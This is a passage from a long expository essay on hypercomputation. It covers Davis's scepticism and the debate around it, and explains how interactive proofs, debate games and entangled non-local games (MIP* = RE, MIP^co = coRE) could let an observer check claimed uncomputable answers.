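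A broader version of his premise covers both kinds of design. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, explain that he thought a machine could go beyond Turing's limit only by violating the finiteness conditions in Turing's analysis. A weight with infinitely many usable digits violates them, and so does a computation with infinitely many steps. This does not prove that such designs are physically impossible, and Davis did not claim that it did. In the 2004 chapter, he answered "Of course not" to his own question of whether we can exclude some new development that makes an uncomputable quantity physically real.

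### Who has the burden of proof?

In January 2004 a member of the mailing list recommended a survey of hypercomputation by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Davis replied in *Computing more than the Turing machine* (2004) that he strongly disagreed "with all of this". In March, Ord defended a neutral position. He saw no more reason to reject a universe that allows hypercomputation than people had to reject a non-Euclidean universe before general relativity, and he thought both possibilities deserved equal weight until somebody settled the matter.

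In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), Davis wrote that "No one is arguing against the *possibility*". But he believed that Turing's model covers every device that obeys the laws of physics as we understand them, so it would take an "astounding" discovery to go beyond it. He thought the people who expect such a discovery have to make the case. In *more on Toby Ord* (2004), he then compared them to builders of perpetual motion machines. He granted that a discovery could conceivably overturn the laws of thermodynamics too, but asked what we would say to somebody who called for neutrality about perpetual motion. Ord called this "a very good question".

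Comparing a hypercomputer to a perpetual motion machine is only partly fair. A perpetual motion machine would break laws that experimenters have tested directly in many ways, but no established law of physics requires nature to be computable. Davis relied instead on arguments from other laws, and referred Ord to the logician Robin Gandy, who had extended Turing's analysis from people to machines in 1980.

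Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, summarises Gandy's argument, which starts from these principles:

- A machine has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next.
- There is a limit to how many levels of parts within parts a state can have.
- Each state can be put together from parts of limited size in only one way.
- Each part of the next state depends only on a limited part of the current one.

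The last principle reflects two physical limits, that atoms have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. Gandy proved that an ordinary Turing machine can compute anything that a machine obeying the principles can, even one that changes many of its parts at once. He also showed that weakening the principles significantly, in almost any way, would make every function on the whole numbers computable. The neural network is suspicious for the same reason, because with unrestricted weights it can recognise any set, not just the set of halting programs.

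Nayebi agreed with Davis's conclusion but thought his arguments proved too little. Pointing out a hidden infinity in one design, or a vague step in another, does not rule out other designs. Nayebi preferred Gandy's principles because they apply to whole classes of machines.

Gandy considered only discrete, deterministic devices. Copeland and Oron Shagrir replied that Gandy's principles were not general enough, and described idealised Newtonian and relativistic machines that violate them and compute uncomputable functions. Nayebi answered that an idealised machine is not enough, since the dispute is about what real-world physics allows. That seems right, but it means that Gandy's theorem cannot settle the dispute until someone shows that real devices obey his principles.

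Davis also argued from experience, writing in a passage Cooper quotes that the success of modern computers makes any more general form of computation "extremely doubtful". Cooper thought this view had become hard to maintain, and cited Philip Welch's remark that proving hypercomputation impossible may be like proving that "fairies are logically impossible". Welch's remark would be a good reply to a claimed proof of impossibility, but Davis claimed only that hypercomputers were very unlikely.

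Davis and Copeland also disagreed about what Turing intended. Copeland traced hypercomputation back to the oracle machines in Turing's 1939 paper, and wrote that "The search is on for some practicable way of implementing an oracle". Davis replied that Turing had introduced these machines only to solve a technical problem about definability and was not proposing that anyone build one. Even if Copeland were right about Turing's intentions, that would not make such a machine more likely to work.

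### Finitely many outputs

The 2006 paper opens with an imagined unveiling of the world's first hypercomputer. Its engineers guarantee that it will print an uncomputable sequence of numbers. But the audience will only ever see finitely many of them, and no finite number of them can show that the sequence is uncomputable. According to Chow, Davis also quoted the logician Dana Scott making essentially the same argument.

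Ord replied that even if we could never tell whether a machine was a hypercomputer, that would not rule out the existence of hypercomputers. Davis answered, "Of course not," but added that being unable to tell "certainly counts against" such a machine's "possible usefulness".

Davis's claim about usefulness is too strong if it covers every use of the device. Even a device that nobody trusts would be very useful as a source of halting times and proofs, because an observer can check both. His objection does apply when the device outputs only "never halts" for a program that no one can prove runs forever. People would most want a hypercomputer for answers of this kind.

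Tennant (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, went further than Davis and suggested that a truth of this kind must be knowable. In his view, if nobody could ever know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact about whether it is one, and it is sensible neither to assert nor to deny that it is. He allowed that someone might reach a conclusion by reasoning from general principles and the device's design, but said that supporters of hypercomputation would have to explain how. Chow, who had mostly sided with Davis, would not go this far. Awkwardly, Tennant's view also seems to apply to ordinary programs. If nobody could ever know whether some program halts, there would be no fact about whether it does, although most people believe that a program must either stop at some step or run forever.

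Another reply to Davis is that people are not limited to ordinary computation. Apostolos Syropoulos mentioned on the list that Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen consider the human mind to be a hypercomputer. If they are right, people might be able to check answers that the observer in this discussion cannot. Davis wrote in the 2004 chapter that brains surely execute algorithms and that nobody knows whether they do anything else, though Ockham's razor favours the view that they don't. The work on five-state machines gives no sign that people can compute more than an ordinary computer can, since the collaborators settled the hard cases with proofs that an ordinary program could in principle have found by searching.

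### Would the argument also rule out multiplication?

Chow admired Davis's chapter, but it bothered him that the same argument applies to a pocket calculator. Engineers can check that the calculator behaves like a particular finite machine. People think that this machine would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, but Chow could not see how the observations ruled out that it would be a hypercomputer.

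He called such alternatives "Kripkensteinian", after Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks how a person's past sums show that they meant addition by "plus", rather than a rule that gives different results for numbers they have never added. Chow added that even counting marbles in a jar depends on assumptions, for example that none enter or leave, and that a second count would give the same number.

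Davis himself emphasised a fact that strengthens this objection. Calvert and colleagues report that he noted that every real computer has a fixed limit on its time and memory, and is therefore much weaker than a Turing machine. So a Turing machine is also an idealisation that nobody has observed. When Taranovsky objected that a hypercomputer must accept inputs of any length, Chow similarly replied that a Turing machine must do so too, by definition.

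Kelly and Schulte's classification only partly answers Chow's objection. It gives a good reason to treat the two claims differently, because a test can settle on "true" for a genuine multiplier but not for a device that genuinely decides halting with yes/no answers. But Davis argued from finitely many outputs instead, and that argument is still open to Chow's objection.

The classification also does not separate computable devices from uncomputable ones, since it puts the claim to be a consistent guessing oracle in the same group as the claim to multiply. This supports Chow's later remark in the debate that the line between computable and uncomputable is "the wrong distinction to be thinking about".

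Chow illustrated this with the question of whether ZFC plus a further axiom is consistent. A program can search for a contradiction in that theory and halt if it finds one. It is trivial to build one computer that always answers "halts" and another that always answers "doesn't halt". One of them is right about this program, but people have no way to tell which one.

### The Finite Verification Thesis

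The day after his first post, Chow (2004) partly answered his own objection in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*. He now thought the question of which ideal machine a real computer resembles was a distraction. He proposed instead that if people can verify a computation with finite observations and resources, they can have a kind of certainty about it that they cannot have about other computations. He called this the Finite Verification Thesis.

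This thesis is about individual computations, so it avoids the problem with calculators. Anybody can check that 12 times 13 is 156 without knowing what the calculator would do with numbers too large to type in. Some "never halts" answers have no finite check of this kind.

Ord saw no reason to accept the thesis. He imagined a machine that uses some infinite process to answer halting questions and prints the answers on paper. People have used the answers for 1,000 years and checked them with the most powerful ordinary computers without noticing an error. Physics has been stable for just as long and explains how the machine works. Ord asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept its answers. He said he would doubt the machine if somebody proved it could not exist, but Chow was claiming only that nobody could trust it.

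Chow replied that if no experiment could distinguish two physical theories, even in principle, people would have to choose between them on grounds less compelling than direct refutation. This reply applies to the error-free record in Ord's example, because a counterfeit could match that record by simulating programs for longer than any of the ordinary computers did. The case that the machine is a hypercomputer therefore has to rest mostly on the explanation from physics.

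Others on the list also thought a theory could justify trust. Aatu Koskensilta, in a message that Chow quotes, imagined a well-accepted theory implying that some apparatus can decide statements of the form "no number is a counterexample" and supply a counterexample whenever the statement is false. He thought people could be as confident in this theory as in any current one, and could test the apparatus on statements whose truth they already knew. Chow thought this picture left out some crucial points. Shipman compared trusting the results of such an experiment to accepting computer-assisted proofs, which people accept partly because they believe the theory behind the computers.

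Chow and Ord were partly arguing about different things. The thesis concerns certainty, but Ord asked whether anyone would refuse to accept the answers. A person could trust the machine in Ord's story and, without contradiction, still be more certain that 12 times 13 is 156 than that the machine's answers are right.

Davis did not demand certainty even in mathematics. De Mol and colleagues quote him as saying he would be "very very skeptical" of a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but would not say he *knew* it was wrong. By this standard, a hypercomputer whose answers are uncertain might still deserve some trust, though that leaves open how much and what would justify it.

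### Later critics

Several later writers accepted Davis's conclusion for other reasons. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, concluded that no machine in the actual world could complete infinitely many steps. Nayebi thought that researchers who want to go beyond Turing's model should give up on infinities. He suggested that they work instead on computable problems that take too long to solve in practice, and on computers that interact continuously with their physical surroundings. He thought a Turing machine working alone was a poor model of such computers.

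Davis's objections were still part of the debate in 2022. *Machines that perform measurements*, published that year in *Theoretical Computer Science*, cites his points about uncomputable inputs and finite data. *Nature inspired algorithms with randomized hypercomputational perspective*, published the same year in *Information Sciences*, describes hypercomputation as neither proved nor completely refuted.

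Davis had said only that a hypercomputer nobody could recognise would be less useful. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini went further and made usefulness part of the definition of computing. In *Deflating Hypercomputation*, a blog post about one of his papers, he wrote that a process counts as computation only if an observer such as a human can use it to obtain the desired values of a function. He argued that none of the recent proposals for hypercomputers meets this condition, so none is a genuine computing device. Like Davis, he left open that someone might find a scheme that works, but he was "not holding [his] breath".

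## Can a device prove its answers through questioning?

Davis imagined an audience watching a hypercomputer print its numbers. An observer can also question the device, choosing the questions at random so that its answers can't be prepared in advance. In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, formalized this idea as the *interactive proof*, in which a powerful *prover* (here, the device) tries to convince a limited *verifier* (the observer) that a claim is true.

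### Telling two graphs apart

Leitsch and colleagues suggested testing a claimed hypercomputer with an interactive proof about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic, because only the hexagon is in one piece.

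If the device answers that two graphs are isomorphic, it can supply the relabelling as a certificate. Nobody knows a certificate that would let the observer quickly check the opposite answer for every pair of graphs. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP*=RE*, explain how the observer can check it by asking questions:

1. The observer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
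2. The observer scrambles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the result to the device.
3. The device has to answer which graph the observer chose.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough device will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the device can only guess. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore survives N rounds with probability 2^−N, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. This holds however much computing power the device has, as long as it cannot see the coin.

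Leitsch and colleagues write that after N rounds the observer can be sure with probability 1 − 2^−N that the graphs differ. But 2^−N is the chance that a false claim passes, and how sure the observer should be also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Passing the test does not show that the device is a hypercomputer, because an ordinary program can compare two graphs by trying every relabelling. The test is more useful for checking a claim about speed.

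### Visitors who have solved chess

In a standard interactive proof, the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the claim's length in steps. Some prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, but no prover can get it to accept a false one with probability above 1/3. As with program checkers, repeating the proof makes a mistake very unlikely. IP is the class of problems whose true "yes" answers all have such proofs.

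For several years researchers thought IP was fairly small. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how this changed within two weeks. On 13 December 1989 Lance Fortnow e-mailed colleagues a method he had found with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

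The method turns logic into arithmetic. Take the formula "x and not y", where x and y can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The polynomial x(1 − y) is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values for all four combinations gives 1, because only x = 1, y = 0 makes the formula true. Suppose the device claims that the total is 2:

1. The device has to add up the two cases y = 0 and y = 1 and give the result as a polynomial in x. The true result is x. But the observer checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, so the device has to give something false, such as 2x.
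2. The observer picks a random value for x, say 5. The device's polynomial gives 10 and the true one gives 5, so the device now has another false claim to defend.
3. The device has to give a polynomial in y for x = 5. The true one is 5 − 5y, but the values at y = 0 and y = 1 now have to add up to 10, so the device gives 10 − 10y.
4. The observer picks y = 7. The device's polynomial gives −60. The observer works out 5 × (1 − 7) = −30 and rejects the claim.

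The observer would have missed the false claim only by picking x = 0 or y = 1, where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree n agree in at most n places, so the device has little chance of passing off a false claim if the observer picks from a large range of numbers. Babai puts this chance below nk/N for a formula of length n with k variables, where N is the number of values the observer can pick from. The observer needs only 1,000 rounds for a formula with 1,000 variables, even though those variables have 2^1000 combinations of values.

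Shamir extended the method to formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there is". When these formulas are translated directly into polynomials, each "for all" doubles the degree, and the polynomials soon become too long to write down. Shamir solved this by renaming the variables often enough that none passes through more than two "for all"s.

Claims about two-player games have this alternating form. "White can force a win" means that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is another move for White, and so on. In Henry Yuen's short story *A visit from Alice and Bob*, two visitors use an interactive proof to convince a sceptic that they can solve such problems for chess and Go.

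Yuen's story sets a polynomial limit on the number of moves. The blog post *Heh* (2008) explains that without such a limit, chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, which may be too hard for a single prover. The post also points out that proving White can win from one position does not show that the prover plays perfectly in all positions.

The observer can get closer to testing the general claim with a theorem of Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, which covers the hardest problems in PSPACE. If a device correctly answers most questions drawn at random from a certain distribution, a program that consults it can correctly answer *any* question about that problem with high probability. The observer therefore draws questions from that distribution and asks the device to prove each answer.

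### Why a time limit rules out halting

Could a halting oracle prove its answers in the same way? Suppose that the verifier's time has some computable limit, which can be far larger than a polynomial. Only finitely many conversations fit within the limit, and an ordinary program can arrange them all in a tree. Starting from the ends of the conversations, the program then works backwards:

- Where it is the prover's turn, it chooses the reply with the best chance of acceptance.
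- Where it is the verifier's turn, it averages over all the coin tosses that fit the conversation so far.

The number at the start of the tree is the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. The claim is true if this number is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3. An ordinary program can therefore decide every claim that has a proof of this kind. Since no ordinary program decides halting, no questioning with a computable time limit can prove all of a halting oracle's correct answers. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) notes that for IP, the search takes only polynomial memory, which is why IP contains nothing beyond PSPACE.

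The search also produces the best replies. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could use them to pass any such test, so passing one can never show that the device does something uncomputable.

Suppose instead that the observer must accept true claims in finite time but may wait forever on false ones. The device can then prove every true "halts" answer by giving the halting time. Babai reports that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved that, in this setting, a verifier that can toss coins needs only a fixed, finite amount of memory to check "yes" answers to any problem in RE.

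The device still can't prove every true "never halts" answer. If it could, an ordinary program could confirm all these answers by searching for a finite table of replies that usually convinces the verifier, as in the earlier proof that halting has no program checker. No ordinary program can confirm them all. Questioning can make a check much shorter, but it only lets the observer confirm answers that an ordinary search could also confirm.

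### Questioning two devices in separate rooms

Suppose the visitors leave two devices, and the observer puts them in separate rooms. The devices can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. Here they also share no quantum entanglement; the next section covers entangled devices.

Ji and colleagues explain the advantage of separation with a problem about cutting a graph, which means dividing its points into two groups. The observer knows that either some cut has at least 90% of the lines running between the groups, or no cut has more than 60%. The devices claim the first. For simplicity, every point has the same number of lines. The observer picks a random line and sends each device one of its two endpoints, chosen at random. Each device answers 0 or 1 for the group that its point belongs to. Their answers have to match if they received the same point and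 differ if they received different points.

A single device that received both points could always give suitable answers without having a cut. Separated devices can't do this, because neither receives the other's point. If the claim is true, they can pass at least 95% of the time by following the cut, and if it is false, they can pass at most 90% of the time. Repeating the test distinguishes the two cases. For a graph with 2^1000 points, each question is only about 1,000 bits long.

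MIP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers several separated devices can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. In January 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every true "yes" answer has a certificate that an ordinary computer can check in exponential time.

The result gives the observer a much faster way to check a long run. Suppose the devices claim that a program halts within 2^1000 steps. The full record of the run is a table with a row for each step, and each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above. Checking a few random entries would probably miss a single error, so the observer asks about an encoded version of the table instead. The encoding extends the table to a polynomial, just as x(1 − y) extends a formula to values other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so changing one entry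 changes almost the whole encoding.

The observer uses the second device to check that the first one answers from a single table. The observer asks the first device a series of questions, then asks the second device one of them, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if the answers differ. Since the second device receives only that question, its answer can't depend on the others. If the first device's answers do depend on the other questions, they may differ from the second device's. The whole check takes roughly a fixed power of 1,000 steps, while simulating the run could take 2^1000 steps.

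Two separated devices can also prove that a program is still running after 2^1000 steps. But even this method is hopeless for the six-state machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, because the number of digits in its halting time is itself a tower of exponents almost as tall. Separating the devices also does not help them prove that a program never halts, because an ordinary program can search through all pairs of strategies.

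### Proofs that rely on cryptography

If there is only one device, cryptography can replace the second. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, say 256 bits. The device gives the observer a hash of the encoded table, and the observer asks for a few randomly chosen entries. The device sends each entry with further hashes that let the observer check that the entry comes from the original table. This allows very short proofs about very long computations.

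To change an entry without being caught, the device would have to find two different texts with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more texts than 256-bit strings, but the proof relies on them being too hard to find. With a good hash function, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find one.

A halting oracle could easily find two texts with the same hash. It could determine whether a program halts if the program goes through all pairs of texts and stops when it finds such a pair, and then work out the texts one character at a time, as the observer did earlier when looking for a formal proof. So if the visitors' claim is true, their device can forge the proof. The box that simulates every program for N steps could do so too, if N is large enough. The proof would convince only an observer who knew that the device was too weak to break the hash function, and the visitors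 claim the opposite. The test with two graphs does not have this weakness, because no amount of computing power reveals the observer's coin toss.

### Two devices that disagree

Leitsch and colleagues asked whether one hypercomputer should be allowed to verify another. An observer could set two devices against each other when one, the *defender*, answers that a program p halts and the other, the *challenger*, answers that it never does. The observer asks the defender for a halting time and runs p for that many steps. If p has stopped by then, the defender wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

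If p halts, an able and honest defender can name the right time and win. If p never halts, any time the defender names will be wrong, so the challenger wins without doing anything. The observer therefore reaches the right verdict as long as the device with the right answer is able and honest, even if the observer does not know beforehand which device that is.

This gives the observer a verdict on "never halts" after a finite time, which no single device could always provide. It is not a confirmation, though, because it depends on the assumption that the defender would have named a halting time if there was one. A defender that is too weak might name too small a number. If both devices come from the same visitors, the defender might also lose on purpose, and the observer would then accept "never halts" for a program that halts. (In debates between AI models, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator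 Debate* (2025) explains, an honest model may be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument even if it knows that there is one.)

The observer also has to assume that the defender finishes writing its number. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2012) describes debates in which one prover can accuse the other of starting a message that will never end. The verifier can test the accusation because the messages should not exceed a known length. The observer can't test the defender this way because halting times have no such limit.

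Each contest ends in finite time if the defender finishes its number. But the observer can't work out beforehand how long a contest might take, because the longest halting time grows faster than any computable function of program length.

### A game for every statement of arithmetic

The same contest works for harder questions if the devices take turns. Whenever the disputed claim contains "there is a number", the defender names one, and whenever it contains "for all numbers", the challenger names one. After the last number is named, the observer does a finite calculation to see who has won.

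| Claim | Moves | What the observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Program p halts | The defender names t | Whether p has stopped by step t |
| There are infinitely many twin primes | The challenger names n, and the defender names a pair above n | Whether both numbers are prime and two apart |
| Program q halts on all but finitely many inputs | The defender names N, the challenger names an input n above N, and the defender names t | Whether q, given n, has stopped by step t |

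If there are only finitely many twin primes, the challenger can name a number beyond the last pair, and the defender will have no valid reply. If there are infinitely many, the defender can always find a larger pair.

Logicians call this a semantic game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Charles Sanders Peirce explained "every" and "some" in 1898 by who chooses the object. Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka developed the idea from the late 1950s. A sentence is true if and only if the defender has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the challenger does. If the sentence is false, the challenger has a winning strategy, because one player always does in a game of this kind with a fixed number of moves. Two devices can therefore settle any sentence of arithmetic in front of an ordinary observer, if the device on the correct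 side plays perfectly.

In Taylor's setting, a single device names the numbers, and any false claim it makes can be refuted. But the observer has to search for the counterexample, which can take arbitrarily long. An able challenger spares the observer this search by supplying the counterexample.

The devices need more than a halting oracle to play all these games. A halting oracle could find every winning move in the table's first two games. In the twin-prime game, for example, the challenger could use the oracle to check whether a search for a pair above n ever halts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the answer is no. But in the game about q, finding N can require a stronger oracle. The observer sees only one play, and a strong defender of a false claim can win it if the challenger doesn't find the right moves.

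### When the judge has little time

With a polynomial-time judge, two opposing devices can settle far fewer questions. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed training AI models by having them argue in front of a human judge, proves that debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE. Debate cannot solve more, because an ordinary program can work out the best moves with polynomial memory by storing only one line of play at a time.

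One of the paper's examples is the number of primes up to x. Suppose x is 2^1000. The defender could state the total and a separate count for each half of the range. The challenger picks a half whose count it disputes, and the defender divides that half again. After 1,000 rounds one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the total was wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong at every stage, so an able challenger can always lead the judge to an error.

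A single prover facing random questions also reaches PSPACE, but a debate doesn't need the judge to toss coins, because the challenger picks out the weak point. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to read only part of the transcript, and that the number of places to read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

The judge can settle more problems by questioning the two opponents privately. According to *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010), this method covers exactly the problems in EXP, which an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. If there is any computable limit on the judge's time, an ordinary program could work out which side should win.

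## Can two separated devices prove that a program never halts?

Two separated devices that share no entanglement can't prove every true "never halts" answer, because an ordinary program could search through all their strategies. If they do share entanglement, whether this search still works depends on how physicists describe two separated quantum systems. Under one description, the devices can convince the observer of any true "never halts" answer, leaving as little doubt as the observer likes.

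### Games for two devices that cannot communicate

A *non-local game* is a test for two devices, which play on the same side:

1. The observer picks two questions, x and y, at random from a distribution that the devices know, and sends x to one device and y to the other.
2. The first device replies with a and the second with b. Neither learns the other's question.
3. A fixed rule, which the devices also know, determines from x, y, a and b whether they win.

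The graph cut test in the previous section was a game of this kind. The *value* of a game is the highest chance of winning that strategies can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

The best-known example is the CHSH game, named after four physicists who published the idea behind it in 1969. Each question and each answer is 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, the answers must differ, and otherwise they must match. Suppose each device has a fixed answer to each question. To win on the three pairs of questions that require matching answers, the devices would have to give the same answer to everything, and then they would lose when both questions are 1. So they can win on at most three of the four pairs, or 75% of the time. Tossing coins together beforehand does not help, because each result only selects a fixed strategy.

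Two devices can do better if they share a pair of entangled photons. If they measure the photons' polarisation at angles θ apart, their results match with probability cos²θ. The first device measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1. The second measures at 22.5° for question 0 and at −22.5° for question 1. For the three pairs of questions that require a match, the angles are 22.5° apart and the results match about 85.4% of the time. When both questions are 1, the angles are 67.5° apart and the results differ about 85.4% of the time. According to Ji and colleagues, no entangled strategy wins more often than this.

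The photons do not carry messages between the devices. Each device's results look like fair coin tosses, whatever question the other device received. The correlation appears only when someone compares the two lists of answers.

### Why entanglement defeats the search

The search works without entanglement because the devices then have only finitely many fixed strategies in any one game. Entangled devices can share a quantum system of any size, such as one pair of photons or a thousand pairs. Physicists measure this size by the system's dimension, which doubles with each extra pair. For any given dimension, a program can estimate how well the devices can do by trying a fine grid of possible states and measurements. It can then repeat this with a larger dimension and a finer grid.

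If some strategy wins more than half the time, this search will eventually find one. If none does, the search never ends, because a larger system might still do better. The observer has the same problem when waiting for a program to halt.

Entanglement could make the devices' proofs weaker or stronger. It might help them win a game in support of a false claim, or it might help them win games about claims that were previously too hard to prove. MIP\* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers entangled devices can prove to a polynomial-time observer. For years researchers did not know how large this class was. In 2012 Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed that MIP\* contains everything that devices without entanglement can prove. In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright showed that it also contains problems whose certificates take doubly exponential time to check.

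### Checking a run of any length

In January 2020, Ji and colleagues announced that MIP\* = RE. They showed how to turn any program M into a non-local game with the following properties:

- If M halts, some entangled strategy wins the game every time.
- If M never halts, no strategy that uses a finite entangled system wins with probability above 1/2.

Writing down the game, choosing the questions and scoring the answers all take time polynomial in the length of M, however long M runs. So in principle, two entangled devices could convince an observer in a reasonable time that the six-state machine from earlier halts, even though it runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps.

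The construction uses an infinite series of games, one for each number n. Ji and colleagues define the scoring rule of game n as follows:

1. Run M for n steps. If it halts, the devices win, whatever they answered.
2. Otherwise, score the answers by the rules of a *compressed* version of game 2^n.

Game 2^n requires the observer to run M for 2^n steps, but in the compressed version the observer makes the devices do most of that work, and its own work grows only polynomially with n. If the series starts at n = 10, for example, the next games are number 1,024 and number 2^1024, which has 309 digits. The observer plays only the first game. The rules of each game can refer to the compressed form of the next because the scoring program has access to its own text, like the program g that searched for a proof about itself.

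Suppose M halts after T steps. The series eventually reaches a game whose number is at least T, and the devices win that game automatically. Compression preserves perfect strategies, so the devices can also win the game before it every time, and so on back to the first.

If M never halts, no game in the series has an automatic win. Compression also means that winning more than half the time takes roughly as much entanglement in the compressed game as in the original, and at least an amount that grows doubly exponentially with n. Applying this to each game in the series shows that winning the first game more than half the time requires more entanglement than any finite system has.

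The compression itself has three parts:

- **Shorter questions.** Instead of sending long questions, the observer tells the devices to generate them by measuring particles that they share. Each device learns its own question but not the other's. Further tests, similar to the CHSH game, catch devices that share the wrong particles or measure them wrongly.
- **Shorter answers.** Instead of sending long answers, the devices prove that those answers would have won. The observer checks a few entries of an encoded table, as in the previous section.
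- **Repetition.** The first two parts make it easier for the devices to win with a false claim. Playing many copies of a slightly modified game brings the limit back down to 1/2.

The observer's work is short, but the devices may need a very large entangled system. Ji and colleagues also construct, for each n, a game from the shortest program that halts after exactly n steps. The devices can win this game every time, but to win more than half the time they need an entangled system whose dimension grows exponentially with n, so the number of particles grows roughly in proportion to n. The observable universe has far too few particles for a run of 2↑↑↑5 steps.

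In an October 2026 revision, Ji and colleagues report that they used large language models to help formalise their main theorem in Lean, with minor departures from the written proof.

These games can prove that a program halts. Entangled devices of any finite size can't prove every true "never halts" answer in a similar way. If they could, an ordinary computer could confirm all those answers by searching through larger and larger systems, which is impossible.

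### Two descriptions of separated devices

So far we have assumed that each device has its own part of a shared quantum system. In this description, the *tensor-product model*, each device has its own mathematical space of states, and the shared state ψ belongs to the combination of the two spaces. If A is the operator for the first device answering a to question x, and B is the operator for the second device answering b to question y, the probability of these two answers is

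⟨ψ| A ⊗ B |ψ⟩

The symbol ⊗ means that A acts only on the first space and B only on the second.

The *commuting-operator model* does not divide the system into parts. Both devices measure the same system, with a single space of states, and the probability is

⟨ψ| AB |ψ⟩, where AB = BA for every pair of questions and answers.

The condition AB = BA means that the order of the two measurements does not affect the results, so neither device can influence the other by measuring first. Physicists use this model in some versions of quantum field theory, where dividing a system into separate parts can be difficult.

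Every tensor-product strategy is also a commuting-operator strategy, and for finite systems the two models allow exactly the same correlations. Boris Tsirelson, who introduced the comparison, at first claimed that the two models always agree up to arbitrarily small errors. Others later pointed out that this was not obvious, and the question became known as Tsirelson's problem.

Ji and colleagues showed that the two models do not always agree. In their argument, searching through larger and larger systems gives lower limits on a game's value. The *NPA hierarchy*, a method by Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín, gives upper limits by checking more and more of the conditions that commuting measurements must satisfy. These upper limits approach the commuting-operator value. If the two models always agreed, a program could run both methods side by side until it determined whether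 the value was 1 or at most 1/2. It could then decide halting, which is impossible.

MIP* = RE also describes a game whose value differs between the two models. Let M be a program that applies the NPA hierarchy to M's own game and halts if it ever finds that the commuting-operator value is below 1. If M halted, entangled devices could win its game every time, so the value would be 1 and M would not have halted. Therefore M never halts, which means that devices sharing a finite entangled system win at most half the time. The commuting-operator value is still 1, since the hierarchy would otherwise have found an upper bound below 1. This answer to Tsirelson's problem also gave a negative answer to Connes' embedding problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebras that had been open since 1976.

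### A game for programs that never halt

MIPco is the class of problems whose "yes" answers two devices can prove if they follow the commuting-operator model. The NPA hierarchy shows that this class is contained in coRE, because an ordinary program can confirm a "no" answer by waiting for the upper limit to fall far enough. Ji and colleagues thought it plausible that the two classes are equal, and Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, a preprint from October of that year, proved it. For every program p there is a game, again with questions and scoring that take only polynomial time, such that:

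- If p never halts, the commuting-operator value of the game is 1.
- If p halts, the value is below 1/2.

Much of the work was to show that compression also works in the commuting-operator model, where a strategy may have no finite approximation. Lin did this with a special class of infinite strategies that behave much like finite ones and can approximate the correlations of all the others. The rest of the argument needs only compression and the NPA hierarchy. In simplified form, a program that has access to its own text produces game n as follows:

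1. Run p for n steps. If it halts, output a game that nobody can win.
2. Otherwise, apply the NPA hierarchy to game 1 for n steps. If this shows that the value of game 1 is below 1, output a game that everybody wins.
3. Otherwise, output the compressed version of game n + 1.

Step 2 would reward the devices because game 1 is too hard, but the program never reaches this outcome. If it did for some n, game n would have value 1. Compression preserves this, so every earlier game, including game 1, would also have value 1. The hierarchy's result for game 1 would then be wrong, which is impossible.

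If p halts after T steps, game T is unwinnable. Compression also preserves values below 1/2, so game 1 has a value below 1/2. If p never halts, step 1 never outputs an unwinnable game. If game 1 had a value below 1, the hierarchy would eventually show this, and step 2 would output a game that everybody wins, which we have just ruled out. So game 1 has value 1.

The argument shows that a strategy for winning game 1 exists when p never halts, but it does not identify the strategy. The set of commuting-operator correlations includes all its limits, so some strategy in this model wins every time, not just almost every time.

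Lin's paper won the best student paper award in June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, according to *MIP^co = coRE, a stunning fundamental result* (2026), an announcement from QuSoft, the Dutch research centre where Lin worked. Ji and colleagues treat the question as resolved in their revised paper. QuSoft describes the verifier as able to confirm only that statements are false, which may be confusing. The observer can already confirm that p halts by running it, and the devices add evidence that it never halts.

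### How many wins are enough?

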